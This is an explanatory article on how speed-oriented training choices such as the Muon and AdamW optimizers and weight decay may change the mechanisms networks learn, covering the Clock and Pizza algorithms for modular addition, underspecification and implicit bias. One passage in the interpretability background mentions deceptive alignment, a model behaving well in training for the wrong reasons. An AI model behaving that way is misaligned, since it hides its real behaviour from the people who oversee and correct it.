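# How Training Choices Made for Speed Change What a Neural Network Learns Inside

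## Background: training recipes, speed and what happens inside a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Small research networks have thousands of weights, and the largest language models have more than a trillion. A training procedure sets the weights by repeating the same steps many thousands of times. It runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers choose this procedure, but they don't write the computation it produces. Barez, Wu and colleagues describe this as specifying "how models learn, but not what they learn" in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks.

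Engineers often choose between training procedures by how fast each one reaches a given score. A faster procedure might produce the same computation sooner, or it might produce a different computation that scores the same.

### What goes into a recipe

Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss on one token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Engineers average this over many tokens. A loss of 3.28, the target in a contest described below, corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 27 for the right token.

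Calculus supplies the gradient g, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. The plainest one is gradient descent,

w ← w − η g,

where w stands for the weights and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, hence the name stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. AdamW, for years the standard choice for language models, keeps a running record of how large each weight's gradients have been and scales that weight's update to match. Muon, which the researcher Keller Jordan and several collaborators introduced in 2024, works on whole matrices of weights and makes all directions of a matrix's update equally large.

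A regularizer is an addition to training that discourages solutions which merely fit the training examples. The commonest is weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step:

w ← (1 − ηλ) w − η u,

with u the optimizer's update and λ the strength of the decay. Data augmentation changes the examples and keeps their labels, since a photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat after someone crops or mirrors it. A training recipe is all of this together, plus the data, the objective that the loss measures and the schedule by which the learning rate rises and falls. Two runs of one recipe still differ in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and usually the order of the examples. To judge the result, engineers use examples that they kept out of training.

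### Choosing by speed

A speed intervention is a change to the training recipe that people adopt because it lets the network reach a target score in fewer steps, less time or less compute. The purest example of selecting changes this way is the NanoGPT speedrun, a community contest to train a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as fast as possible to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text. Andrej Karpathy's code from early 2024 needed the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100 processors, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Contestants cut that to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 28 October 2026) describes cutting the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by feeding the network retrieved hints from n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens.

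Brunborg also lists the earlier records. One contestant removed the first feed-forward layer, which cut the training time from 163.9 seconds to 163.0. Another put weight decay on a schedule (138.8 to 137), and another varied the batch size over the run (134.9 to 132.2). These changes entered the recipe because they reached a fixed loss a second or two sooner, but any of them might also alter what the network computes.

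A separate track of the contest counts steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect, an AI company that set coding agents to work on this track, explains that contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, such as initialization, learning rate and weight decay. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) gives the pass mark. If L̄ is the mean loss over n runs with different seeds, a recipe has reached the target at the first step where

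(3.28 − L̄) √n ≥ 0.004.

The test uses only the loss, and with eight seeds the mean must be about 3.2786 or lower. Losses at that point vary from seed to seed by roughly 0.0013, so a recipe whose true loss was exactly 3.28 would pass by luck about one time in a thousand.

Muon gained attention through this contest. Replacing AdamW with it set a new record in October 2024, with training about 35% faster, and the next dozen records all kept it. Jordan's *Muon optimizer*, the page that distributes the code, reports that Muon improves sample efficiency (progress per training example) by more than 30% and adds less than 3% to clock time. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that Muon had roughly twice AdamW's computational efficiency on models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, a result cited in *Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026). The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek then used Muon to train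 a model of 1.6 trillion parameters on 33 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) says the laboratory chose Muon for its faster convergence and better training stability. DeepSeek kept AdamW for a few parts, including the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, and trained everything else with Muon.

Which optimizer is faster, though, depends on whether one counts data or training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models and two small image classifiers with both Muon and AdamW, using five matched seeds for each model. After the same amount of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs. After the same amount of time, Muon still led on images, but AdamW led on language by 3 to 7%, measured by the area under the loss curve. AdamW led there because Muon's steps were slower, with updates taking up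 56 to 70% of training time, compared with 6 to 9% for AdamW.

That is well above Jordan's figure of under 3%, and batch size explains much of the gap. Muon increases the arithmetic in a step by at most T·m/B, where T is the number of rounds in its matrix calculation (usually five), m is the width of the matrix and B is the number of tokens in the batch. The speedrun has m = 768 and B = 524,288, which gives 0.7%. The larger of the two language models that Akhtar and colleagues trained has m = 384 and B = 4,096, which gives 47%. Muon's measured slowdown on that model was even greater, and they had not optimized the code, so they warn against assuming that the time ranking holds for large models. When they simulated a user who could try only one setting from the pool, Muon also lost more from the lack of tuning, falling 13.7% short of its best result on average, compared with 7.5% for AdamW.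 Laboratories could therefore choose different optimizers based on the same measurements, depending on whether they are short of data or processor time.

### What interpretability researchers look for

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the inside of a trained network to work out how it computes its outputs. They can describe this computation at two levels. The algorithm is the step-by-step procedure, described separately from the neurons that carry it out. The circuit is the particular set of neurons, weights and attention heads that carries out the algorithm in one network. Attention heads are the components of a transformer, the standard design for language models, that move information from one position in a text to another. We use "mechanism" for both algorithm and circuit where the difference does not matter.

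Researchers began by looking at neurons one by one. As Barez and colleagues recount, Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014 that the early layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, detected edges while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Around 2020 a group of researchers reframed the work as a search for circuits, and others have since traced circuits in language models and in small networks that do arithmetic. Part of the motive is safety. Barez and colleagues argue that measures that work on behaviour alone are not robust against failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training for the wrong reasons. But all these findings come from particular networks, each trained with a particular recipe.

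### Grokking and the modular addition task

Some of the most detailed evidence on mechanisms comes from modular addition, a problem small enough for researchers to analyze an entire network. The network is given two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p, written a + b modulo p. This works like adding hours on a clock, where p = 12 and 9 + 5 gives 2. Experimenters often use p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, and they train on some of these and hold out the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 8 comes after 7.

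Small networks on this task often show grokking, a phenomenon that researchers at OpenAI discovered. The network first fits its training questions perfectly but fails on held-out ones. After a long period of further training with no visible effect, accuracy on the held-out questions rises sharply, often to nearly 100%. Grokking typically appears when the training set is limited and the regularization is strong.

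Researchers who reverse-engineered a transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 found that it represented each number as angles on circles and combined the angles using trigonometric identities. They also found that this mechanism began developing well before held-out accuracy rose.

The network answers every training question correctly both before and after the jump. The early and late networks are therefore behaviourally equivalent on those questions, meaning they perform equally well, even though the early one mostly memorizes the answers and the late one calculates them. It is easy to tell these two networks apart by their scores on held-out questions. It is harder when two networks score the same on those questions too.

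### The argument

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) warn in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that faster optimization "is rarely a free lunch", because changing the optimizer can also change the biases that shape how a network generalizes. The same worry can be extended to the rest of the training recipe.

1. More than one mechanism can solve a task at the same score.
2. Interventions that people choose for speed change which mechanism a network learns.
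3. The metrics that people use to choose those interventions do not show the change.

Conclusion: interpretability findings and audit tools that researchers validated on one recipe need checking again on another.

Premise 1 is the easiest to establish because it needs only one good example. One is modular addition, which networks can learn to do with either of two algorithms that researchers named the Clock and the Pizza. It is much less clear how often this happens on larger tasks.

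The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is easy to test badly. Two training runs that use the same recipe but different seeds produce different weights and often different circuits, so a comparison of recipes has to find a difference larger than the one between seeds. It also has to compare networks at the same score. In the experiments of Akhtar and colleagues, networks trained with Muon scored better than those trained with AdamW after the same amount of data. An internal difference between two such networks might only mean that one was further along in the same learning process.

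Premise 3 concerns held-out loss, steps and seconds, the numbers engineers use to decide what goes into a recipe. Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples. If an accidental pattern predicts the answer in both, a network can rely on it without scoring worse. The premise would fail if changes of mechanism regularly affected the loss curve in ways engineers could learn to recognize.

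The conclusion is only that the old findings need a fresh check, and they may still hold. How badly a finding could fail depends on what it is about. A statement about the algorithm can remain true even if the neurons are completely rearranged, but an audit tool that relies on one particular pattern of activations (the intermediate values a network computes on the way to its output) may stop working.

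### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis, that networks that learn similar tasks arrive at analogous features and circuits, is a credible reason to expect that premise 2 is false. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as an edge at a certain angle. Barez and colleagues count the hypothesis among the core hypotheses of the field. In its strong form, it covers networks with different starting weights, architectures and training recipes.

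Much of the idea's early appeal came from vision. Edge detectors like those in AlexNet appear in the early layers of many image networks, though nobody designs them in. Language models of many sizes contain induction heads, attention heads that continue a sequence which has occurred earlier in the text. There is also a theoretical argument, which is that a task limits how it can be solved. A network that adds correctly on questions it has never seen must somehow reflect the structure of addition, and there may be only a few compact ways to do that. If one of them needs much smaller weights than the others, training with weight decay should tend towards it under any reasonable optimizer, and a faster optimizer would just reach it sooner.

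Modular addition shows why the universality hypothesis must be stated carefully. For p = 113, the trigonometric solution can use any of 56 frequencies, each a different way of winding the numbers around a circle. Solutions that use different frequencies are exact analogues, but their weights are far apart, and renumbering the neurons cannot turn one into another. They therefore count as one algorithm but many circuits. If universality holds only for algorithms, a finding such as "this network adds by combining angles" should carry over to a new training recipe. A tool that looks for one frequency in one place might not carry over, and might fail even on a second seed of the old recipe.

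## When two networks count as computing the same way

Premise 1 is that more than one mechanism can solve a task at the same score. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a different mechanism, and researchers call two networks "the same" in at least four senses. The networks may get the same score on a test set, give the same output on every possible input, follow the same algorithm, or have the same circuit, with matching neurons and weights doing matching jobs. Each sense is stricter than the one before it, and at each step there are known pairs of networks that meet the weaker standard but not the stronger one.

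### Equal scores, different answers

In natural language inference, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on this task 100 times. Every run began from the same pre-trained weights and used the same training set, MNLI. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small final layer that classifies each pair. On held-out MNLI examples, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

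McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs designed to catch shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. By that rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" would imply "The doctor paid the actor." On the category of HANS where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, the networks' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Within that category, accuracy on pairs that swap the subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. The networks were reasonably consistent on the other five categories.

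A network that scores 5% must be following word overlap nearly every time. A network that scores 55% is harder to interpret, because guessing would score 50%. The experiment shows that the networks relied on the shortcut to very different degrees, but not whether any of them had mastered the grammar. Even on MNLI, where the networks scored equally, any two agreed on 93.1% of the 9,815 examples on average, so they disagreed on roughly 680.

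McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier case from 2018, in which Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks on a symbol-replacement task. The networks consistently scored above 99% on ordinary test examples, but their accuracy on the most variable set of unusual examples ranged from almost 0% to over 90%. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, named the general problem underspecification. By their definition, a training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They reported cases in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and other fields where such predictors behaved differently once conditions changed.

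For premise 2, the BERT result shows how much networks trained with different seeds can differ. A researcher who trained one network with each of two recipes and compared them on HANS could find a gap of 50 percentage points caused by the seeds alone.

### Equal outputs, different internals

In principle, enough testing can show whether two networks with the same score also give the same outputs. But two networks that agree on every input can still compute their outputs differently, and no further test of those outputs would reveal the difference.

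Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* with networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. Plotting one neuron's activation at every pixel likewise gives an image of what that neuron contributes.

One of these networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a screen of 15. An evolutionary algorithm altered the weights and wiring of the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in a standard layered form that performs exactly the same computation. They then trained the same architecture from random weights, using gradient descent for 100,000 steps, to reproduce the skull at 256 × 256 pixels.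 The two skulls look the same. Kumar and colleagues call the match exact in one place and "effectively identical" in another. The second description is safer because training only pushes the error towards zero.

The networks look very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and distinct neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. Symmetry appears only at the output layer in the trained network. Kumar and colleagues also varied the weights one at a time. Changing some of the evolved network's weights widened the mouth or made the skull wink, while changing a weight in the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

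They call the trained network's representation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because information about one regularity, such as symmetry, is split into disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent interfere with one another. The two networks differ in algorithm as well as in circuit. One works out a pattern and uses it for both sides of the face, while the other works out the two sides largely separately. This difference shows up when the weights change, as they do in further training, but it can't be seen by comparing the pictures.

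Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network is just as orderly as the evolved one, but with its features spread over combinations of neurons. They looked for such combinations and also changed the weights in random directions, and the disorder remained. They found the same pattern with a butterfly and an apple, and with networks built from more conventional neurons.

The evidence is still narrow because it comes from a position paper with three pictures and compares gradient descent with evolution guided by human taste, which differ much more than AdamW and Muon do. Human visitors never set out to draw a particular skull, and the image's ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later changes built on that symmetry. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that a different regularizer or a modified form of gradient descent might reduce the disorder. The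 skulls are good evidence for premise 1 but provide little evidence about whether changing the optimizer would matter.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition gives a closer comparison because ordinary training produces both networks and a researcher can check every input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59, which has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, and found two algorithms.

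Both begin by placing each number a on a circle at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and k is the frequency, the whole number of times the numbers wind around the circle. They take different steps from these angles to the answer, but both end by giving every candidate answer c a score, called its logit, and choosing the candidate with the highest one.

The Clock adds the two angles, much as a person moves a clock hand forward. It does this by multiplying coordinates, following the identity

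cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. It then compares the resulting angle with the angle of each candidate:

Clock logit for c = cos(w(a + b − c)).

This equals 1 when c is the right answer and is lower for the others.

The Pizza never adds the angles directly. It takes the midpoint between the two points, which usually falls inside the circle. From the rules for adding sines and cosines, the midpoint is

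cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in brackets gives a direction that depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the disc into slices. The direction uses half the angle of the sum, however, and halving creates an ambiguity. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 1 and 8 + 6 both give 2, but their midpoints lie on opposite sides of the centre. The network removes the ambiguity by doubling the angle again, for which it can use the approximation

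|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

The absolute values make opposite points equivalent. The result is

Pizza logit for c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock's formula with an extra factor that depends on how far apart a and b are.

The two algorithms also need different operations. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which a transformer can do with attention. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to compute with ReLU neurons, the common type that replaces negative numbers with zero.

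### Working through 8 + 6 and 9 + 3

On a 12-hour clock at frequency 1, each number is 30° from the next. For 8 + 6, the Pizza's extra factor is |cos 30°| = 0.87. For 9 + 3, it is |cos 90°| = 0. The formulas then give these logits for some of the twelve candidates:

| Candidate answer | 8 + 6, Clock | 8 + 6, Pizza | 9 + 3, Clock | 9 + 3, Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 | **1.00** | 0 |
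| 1 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | **1.00** | **0.87** | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.50 | −0.43 | −1.00 | 0 |

Both algorithms answer 8 + 6 correctly, though the Pizza does so by a slightly smaller margin. The approximation with absolute values puts the point at about 63° instead of the exact 60° for the answer 2, but 2 still scores highest.

The Pizza has no signal for 9 + 3. The numbers 9 and 3 sit opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is its centre. The same is true of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8. Once the network has averaged the two points, it can't distinguish these pairs, even though the right answers are 0, 8 and 10.

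The remedy is to use several circles with different frequencies and add up their logits, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. This works poorly with a modulus of 12, because 9 and 3 are still opposite at every odd frequency, and 0 and 6 land on the same spot at every even frequency. With a prime modulus such as 59, no two numbers are ever exactly opposite or share a spot. Some pairs are still nearly opposite at one frequency, but not at another. For two numbers that differ by 29, the Pizza factor is 0.03 at frequency 1 and 0.999 at frequency 2.

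Zhong and colleagues saw the effect directly when they removed circles from a trained Pizza network. The network answered 32.8% of all questions correctly with a single circle left and 99.7% with its three main circles. A Clock also benefits from several circles, but for a different reason. At p = 59 and frequency 1, the right answer scores only 0.006 higher than its neighbours, so a small error anywhere in the calculation could change the result.

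The Pizza network had also developed three helper circles, which Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas. A helper places the numbers at twice the frequency of its partner but scores the answers at the partner's original frequency, with the sign reversed. Its logit is

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)),

which for 9 + 3 gives the right answer, 0, a full score of 1. The helper is therefore strongest exactly where its partner fails. In a similar network, removing such a circle after 600 passes through the training data lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. In the fully trained Pizza network, removing all three cost just 0.3 points. Zhong and colleagues suspect that weight decay had gradually pruned them away. If so, a regularizer changed how the work was divided inside the network and left the main algorithm in place.

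### Which networks learn which

Accuracy cannot separate a Clock from a Pizza when both answer every question correctly, so Zhong and colleagues devised two measurements.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a network treats its two inputs, a and b. For a given logit, it measures how closely the gradient with respect to the point that represents a lines up with the gradient with respect to the point that represents b. A Pizza averages the points, so the two gradients should be the same. A Clock multiplies them, so the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is, and the gradients generally differ. A typical Pizza network scored 99.4% and a typical Clock network 33.4%.

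Distance irrelevance is based on the extra factor in the Pizza formula. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the logit of the correct answer varied among pairs with the same difference a − b, then divided this by its variation over all pairs. The result is low if the difference explains most of the variation, as it should in a Pizza network. The same Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network scored 0.85.

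As a further check, the researchers isolated one circle in the Pizza network and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

They then trained many one-layer transformers, all with AdamW and the same learning rate and weight decay, and kept only those that reached 100% accuracy on held-out questions. They varied the network's width and its "attention rate". At rate 0, attention gives both inputs the same fixed weight. At rate 1, the network learns its own attention pattern, and values in between mix the two. High rates produced Clocks and low rates produced Pizzas, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary moved towards higher rates in wider networks. At a width of 1,024, eight times the usual 128, they got a Pizza even at rate 1, although it took several tries. They attribute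 this to the ReLU layers gaining more from extra width than attention does.

The two types do not cover every network. Some networks appeared to be hybrids, which is possible if some of their circles work as Clocks and others as Pizzas. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles. The rest used lines and more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. One network with full attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training that later faded.

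These experiments support premise 1 with networks trained in the ordinary way. They do not test premise 2, because they varied width and attention rate, which are part of the architecture, and kept the optimizer the same.

*Clustering and Alignment* (Muşat, 2024) comes closer by varying weight decay in a tiny network that adds modulo 17 and represents each number as a point in a plane. Without weight decay, none of 100 runs arranged the points in a circle, as the Pizza algorithm requires. At the highest weight decay, 18 did, and most of the others formed grids. But at that setting, the networks with circles averaged 60.4% accuracy on held-out questions, while those with other arrangements averaged 46.7%. The two groups were therefore not behaviourally equivalent, and an engineer could have noticed the difference from the scores.

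### Are they really two algorithms?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows the choice to 3, 10, 17 and so on. The second narrows it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

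The activation of a neuron in these networks rises and falls like a wave around one circle, so the neuron responds more loosely, to a group of numbers that are close together on that circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset (a coset here is a set of numbers that share a remainder). Each frequency puts the numbers in a different order around the circle, so the groups for different frequencies overlap in only a few places, and with enough frequencies one answer stands out.

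They prove how many are enough for a simplified network whose logit for c is the sum of cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n) over m randomly chosen frequencies f, where n is the modulus. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For a modulus of n = 59, with ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough, and a modulus a hundred times larger needs only eight. In trained networks of both the Clock and the Pizza design, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues also replaced the first-layer neurons with fitted waves and found that the networks kept 100% accuracy across a wide range of training settings.

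This is a substantial finding about what the networks share, but it does not show that the differences Zhong and colleagues measured are unreal. The simplified logit in the theorem is the Clock's formula summed over several frequencies, so the theorem leaves out the factor that distinguishes the Pizza. McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits can be very different. They compare them to implementations of breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connections, that use different data structures and compile to different machine code.

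Much of the disagreement is about what the word "algorithm" refers to. Zhong and colleagues use it for what the network does with one circle, while McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network, in which each circle only narrows the options.

Several of the same researchers later made the stronger claim that the Clock does not occur in practice (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, a Pizza and a Clock, and examined the inputs to the first layer of ReLU neurons for one frequency in each. If the Clock had already added the angles before that layer, those values should have formed a circle. In both networks they formed a filled disc, the shape that comes from averaging two points. The researchers also trained hundreds of new networks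 and found that the neurons in the two designs responded most strongly to very similar pairs of inputs.

If the claim is right, the best-known example of two learned algorithms for one task is a single algorithm with variations. But some of the researchers' own measurements count against it. In the new networks, they found what they describe as a very strong difference in gradient symmetricity between the two attention designs, and a smaller but still clear difference in distance irrelevance. Neither measurement could classify every individual network, which is a fair criticism of both, but the two groups still differed. They also found that some neurons in networks with learned attention had an extra component that depends on a + b, as in a Clock, and they describe attention as a weak way of multiplying. A disc in the first layer also does not by itself explain why the Clock network's final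 logits hardly depended on a − b.

The new networks were also trained differently. Zhong and colleagues used AdamW with strong decoupled weight decay and processed all the training questions at every step. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used Adam, AdamW's predecessor, with a small coupled weight penalty and batches of 59 questions, and they gave each attention design its own learning rate and penalty. If these differences affect how much a network relies on attention, the two groups may have studied somewhat different populations of networks.

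The networks can also be described in finer detail. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling of the angle by listing the ReLU layer's outputs for all possible inputs. That establishes what the layer computes but not how, and Yip and colleagues explain the layer as carrying out numerical integration. Two Pizzas that doubled the angle by different methods would count as the same in Zhong and colleagues' description but as different in this one.

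### A formal criterion

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) gives a definition of sameness that makes the choice of level explicit. In this framework, an interpretation describes a computation using chosen variables and steps. It fits a network if parts of the network's circuit can map onto those variables and the description then predicts the network's outputs within a stated tolerance. Any setting of the weights that the interpretation fits is an implementation of it. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

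In practice, approximate equivalence is enough. Sun and Toneva take each implementation of one interpretation, measure its distance to the nearest implementation of the other, and then do the same in the opposite direction. The interpretations are approximately equivalent if the largest of all these distances is below a threshold ε.

Two extreme cases show why the level of description matters. If the description is the complete circuit and only one mapping is allowed, the description has exactly one implementation. Changing any weight then produces a different interpretation, so practically no two trained networks compute the same way. If the description contains only the inputs and the final output, and every mapping is allowed, any network with those outputs implements it. All networks that give the same answers, including the two that draw the skull, would therefore compute the same way.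 Useful descriptions lie between these extremes, and the mathematics does not determine which one to use.

Sun and Toneva also propose a test, Congruity, that does not require anyone to write down the interpretation. Given two networks, it makes a variant of one by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether the original network's activations are closer to those of its variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, both results should be equally likely. The test is repeated many times, with variants of each network. A score near 1 means that the results were split evenly, and a score near 0 means that each network was nearly always closer to its own variants.

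To check the test against known answers, the researchers wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. The researchers turned each program into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks scored at least 96%. Networks built from the same program had high Congruity with one another. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

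The variants of each program are a clear case of one algorithm with many circuits, although Sun and Toneva built them deliberately instead of obtaining them through training. The middling score for the sorting programs is also informative, because these programs all sort but differ in direction and method, and whether they count as different or related depends on whether those differences matter.

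Sun and Toneva then applied the test to language models working out who receives an object in a sentence that names two people. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and the Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, use another. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. However, making the variants requires knowing which parts of a network do not matter, so the test depends on circuit-discovery methods that are not always reliable. Other researchers avoid this problem by checking whether two networks ignore the same changes to their inputs, a definition that concerns behaviour more than internal steps.

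Under Sun and Toneva's criterion, whether the Clock and the Pizza count as the same depends on what the description of each network includes. If it includes the point that the network computes from a and b at one frequency, the two descriptions have different implementations, because a Clock puts that point on the circle and a Pizza usually puts it inside. If it includes only the groups of answers that each frequency favours, the same description can fit both networks.

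The right level of description depends on what someone wants to predict. The description by McCracken and colleagues is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus. Predicting which sums a network will get wrong first when noise disturbs its activations requires knowing whether it is a Pizza, because a Pizza's signal is weakest for numbers that lie nearly opposite each other.

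## How training picks one solution among many

Many settings of a network's weights usually fit the training set equally well. Because they all have the same loss, the one the network ends up with depends on the rest of the training recipe and on the random seed. Any explanation of Premise 2 has to start with this fact, but it needs more, because the premise concerns mechanisms and not just weights. Theorists have studied where optimizers converge, the order in which networks learn the parts of a task, and how weight decay affects the competition between mechanisms.

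### Where training ends

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to end at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. A model with only two weights, x and y, is enough to show it. The model multiplies its first input by x and its second by y, then adds the results. Suppose the only training example is the input (2, 1) with the target 2. The model fits it whenever

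2x + y = 2,

which describes a whole line of solutions. One could single out the solution with the smallest weights, but the answer depends on how one measures size:

| Measure of size | Smallest solution (x, y) | Output for the input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm: the ordinary length, √(x² + y²) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| Max-norm: the size of the larger weight | (2/3, 2/3) | 0.67 |
| L1 norm: the sizes of the weights added up | (1, 0) | 0 |

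All three solutions are perfect on the training example, and they give three different answers to a new question.

Different optimizers can reach these points without any explicit requirement to keep the weights small. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent moves in the direction (2, 1), because the gradient is always a multiple of the training input, and meets the line at (0.8, 0.4). Sign descent uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and changes all weights by the same amount, so x and y stay equal and it stops at (2/3, 2/3). A method that changes only the weight with the steepest gradient raises x alone and stops at (1, 0).

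AdamW is close to sign descent because it scales each weight's update separately, leaving little but the sign. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, describe it as a smoothed version of sign descent. They cite a 2017 result by Wilson and colleagues that, on some linear problems, optimizers of this family can end at solutions whose weights all have the same magnitude. Theorists disagree about the general picture. Xie and Li also cite a 2023 derivation by Cattaneo and colleagues that points to small L1 norms. Wang and colleagues argued in 2021 that Adam behaves like plain gradient descent once the loss is nearly zero, because the tiny constant added to the formula for numerical stability then starts to matter.

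### Bounds of size 1/λ

For networks trained with weight decay, theorems for both AdamW and Muon give an upper limit on the size of the final weights. Each optimizer has its own measure of size.

The limit comes from a balance between the optimizer's updates and the decay. In each step, decay of strength λ removes a fraction ηλ of every weight, where η is the learning rate, so a weight of size 1/λ loses η. If the optimizer can add at most η per step, the weight cannot grow past 1/λ. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, show that this holds for any optimizer whose updates are limited in size, whichever norm is used to measure them. Weights that start outside the limit approach it exponentially fast.

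For AdamW the relevant size is the max-norm, so no single weight may exceed 1/λ in magnitude. Xie and Li prove that if AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the loss within this limit, meaning a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for a constrained minimum. The theorem assumes that every step uses the whole training set, that the learning rate never rises, and that its values add up to infinity over an endless run. It also requires β₁ ≤ β₂ < 1, where β₁ and β₂ control how long past gradients and past squared gradients, respectively, influence AdamW's updates.

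Xie and Li tested the bound on a two-layer transformer that learned to predict text. The largest weight settled within 1/λ for suitable values of β₁ and β₂, but not for the common default of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The default meets the theorem's condition on β₁ and β₂, but the theorem covers only runs that converge. With a fixed learning rate η, the bound also requires ηλ to be well below 1 − β₂, but here ηλ was about 0.003 and 1 − β₂ was 0.001. Xie and Li also doubt that weights would reach the bound when small batches make the gradients very noisy, as they usually do in practice.

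For Muon the relevant size is the operator norm, the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch any input. This is the largest of the matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. Chen and colleagues prove that Muon with decoupled weight decay converges to a KKT point of the problem "minimize the loss while keeping the operator norm within 1/λ". Without weight decay, the problem has no such bound. Their proof allows random batches and does not assume convergence, but it requires a smooth loss, gradient noise with bounded variance, and a learning rate that stays below 1/λ and shrinks at a suitable pace.

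The two bounds can differ greatly for large matrices. A 100 × 100 matrix filled with ones has a max-norm of 1 but an operator norm of 100, because the effects of its entries add up rather than cancel. With λ = 1, AdamW's bound allows this matrix but Muon's does not. At equal λ, AdamW's bound allows every matrix that Muon's does, since no entry's absolute value can exceed the matrix's operator norm.

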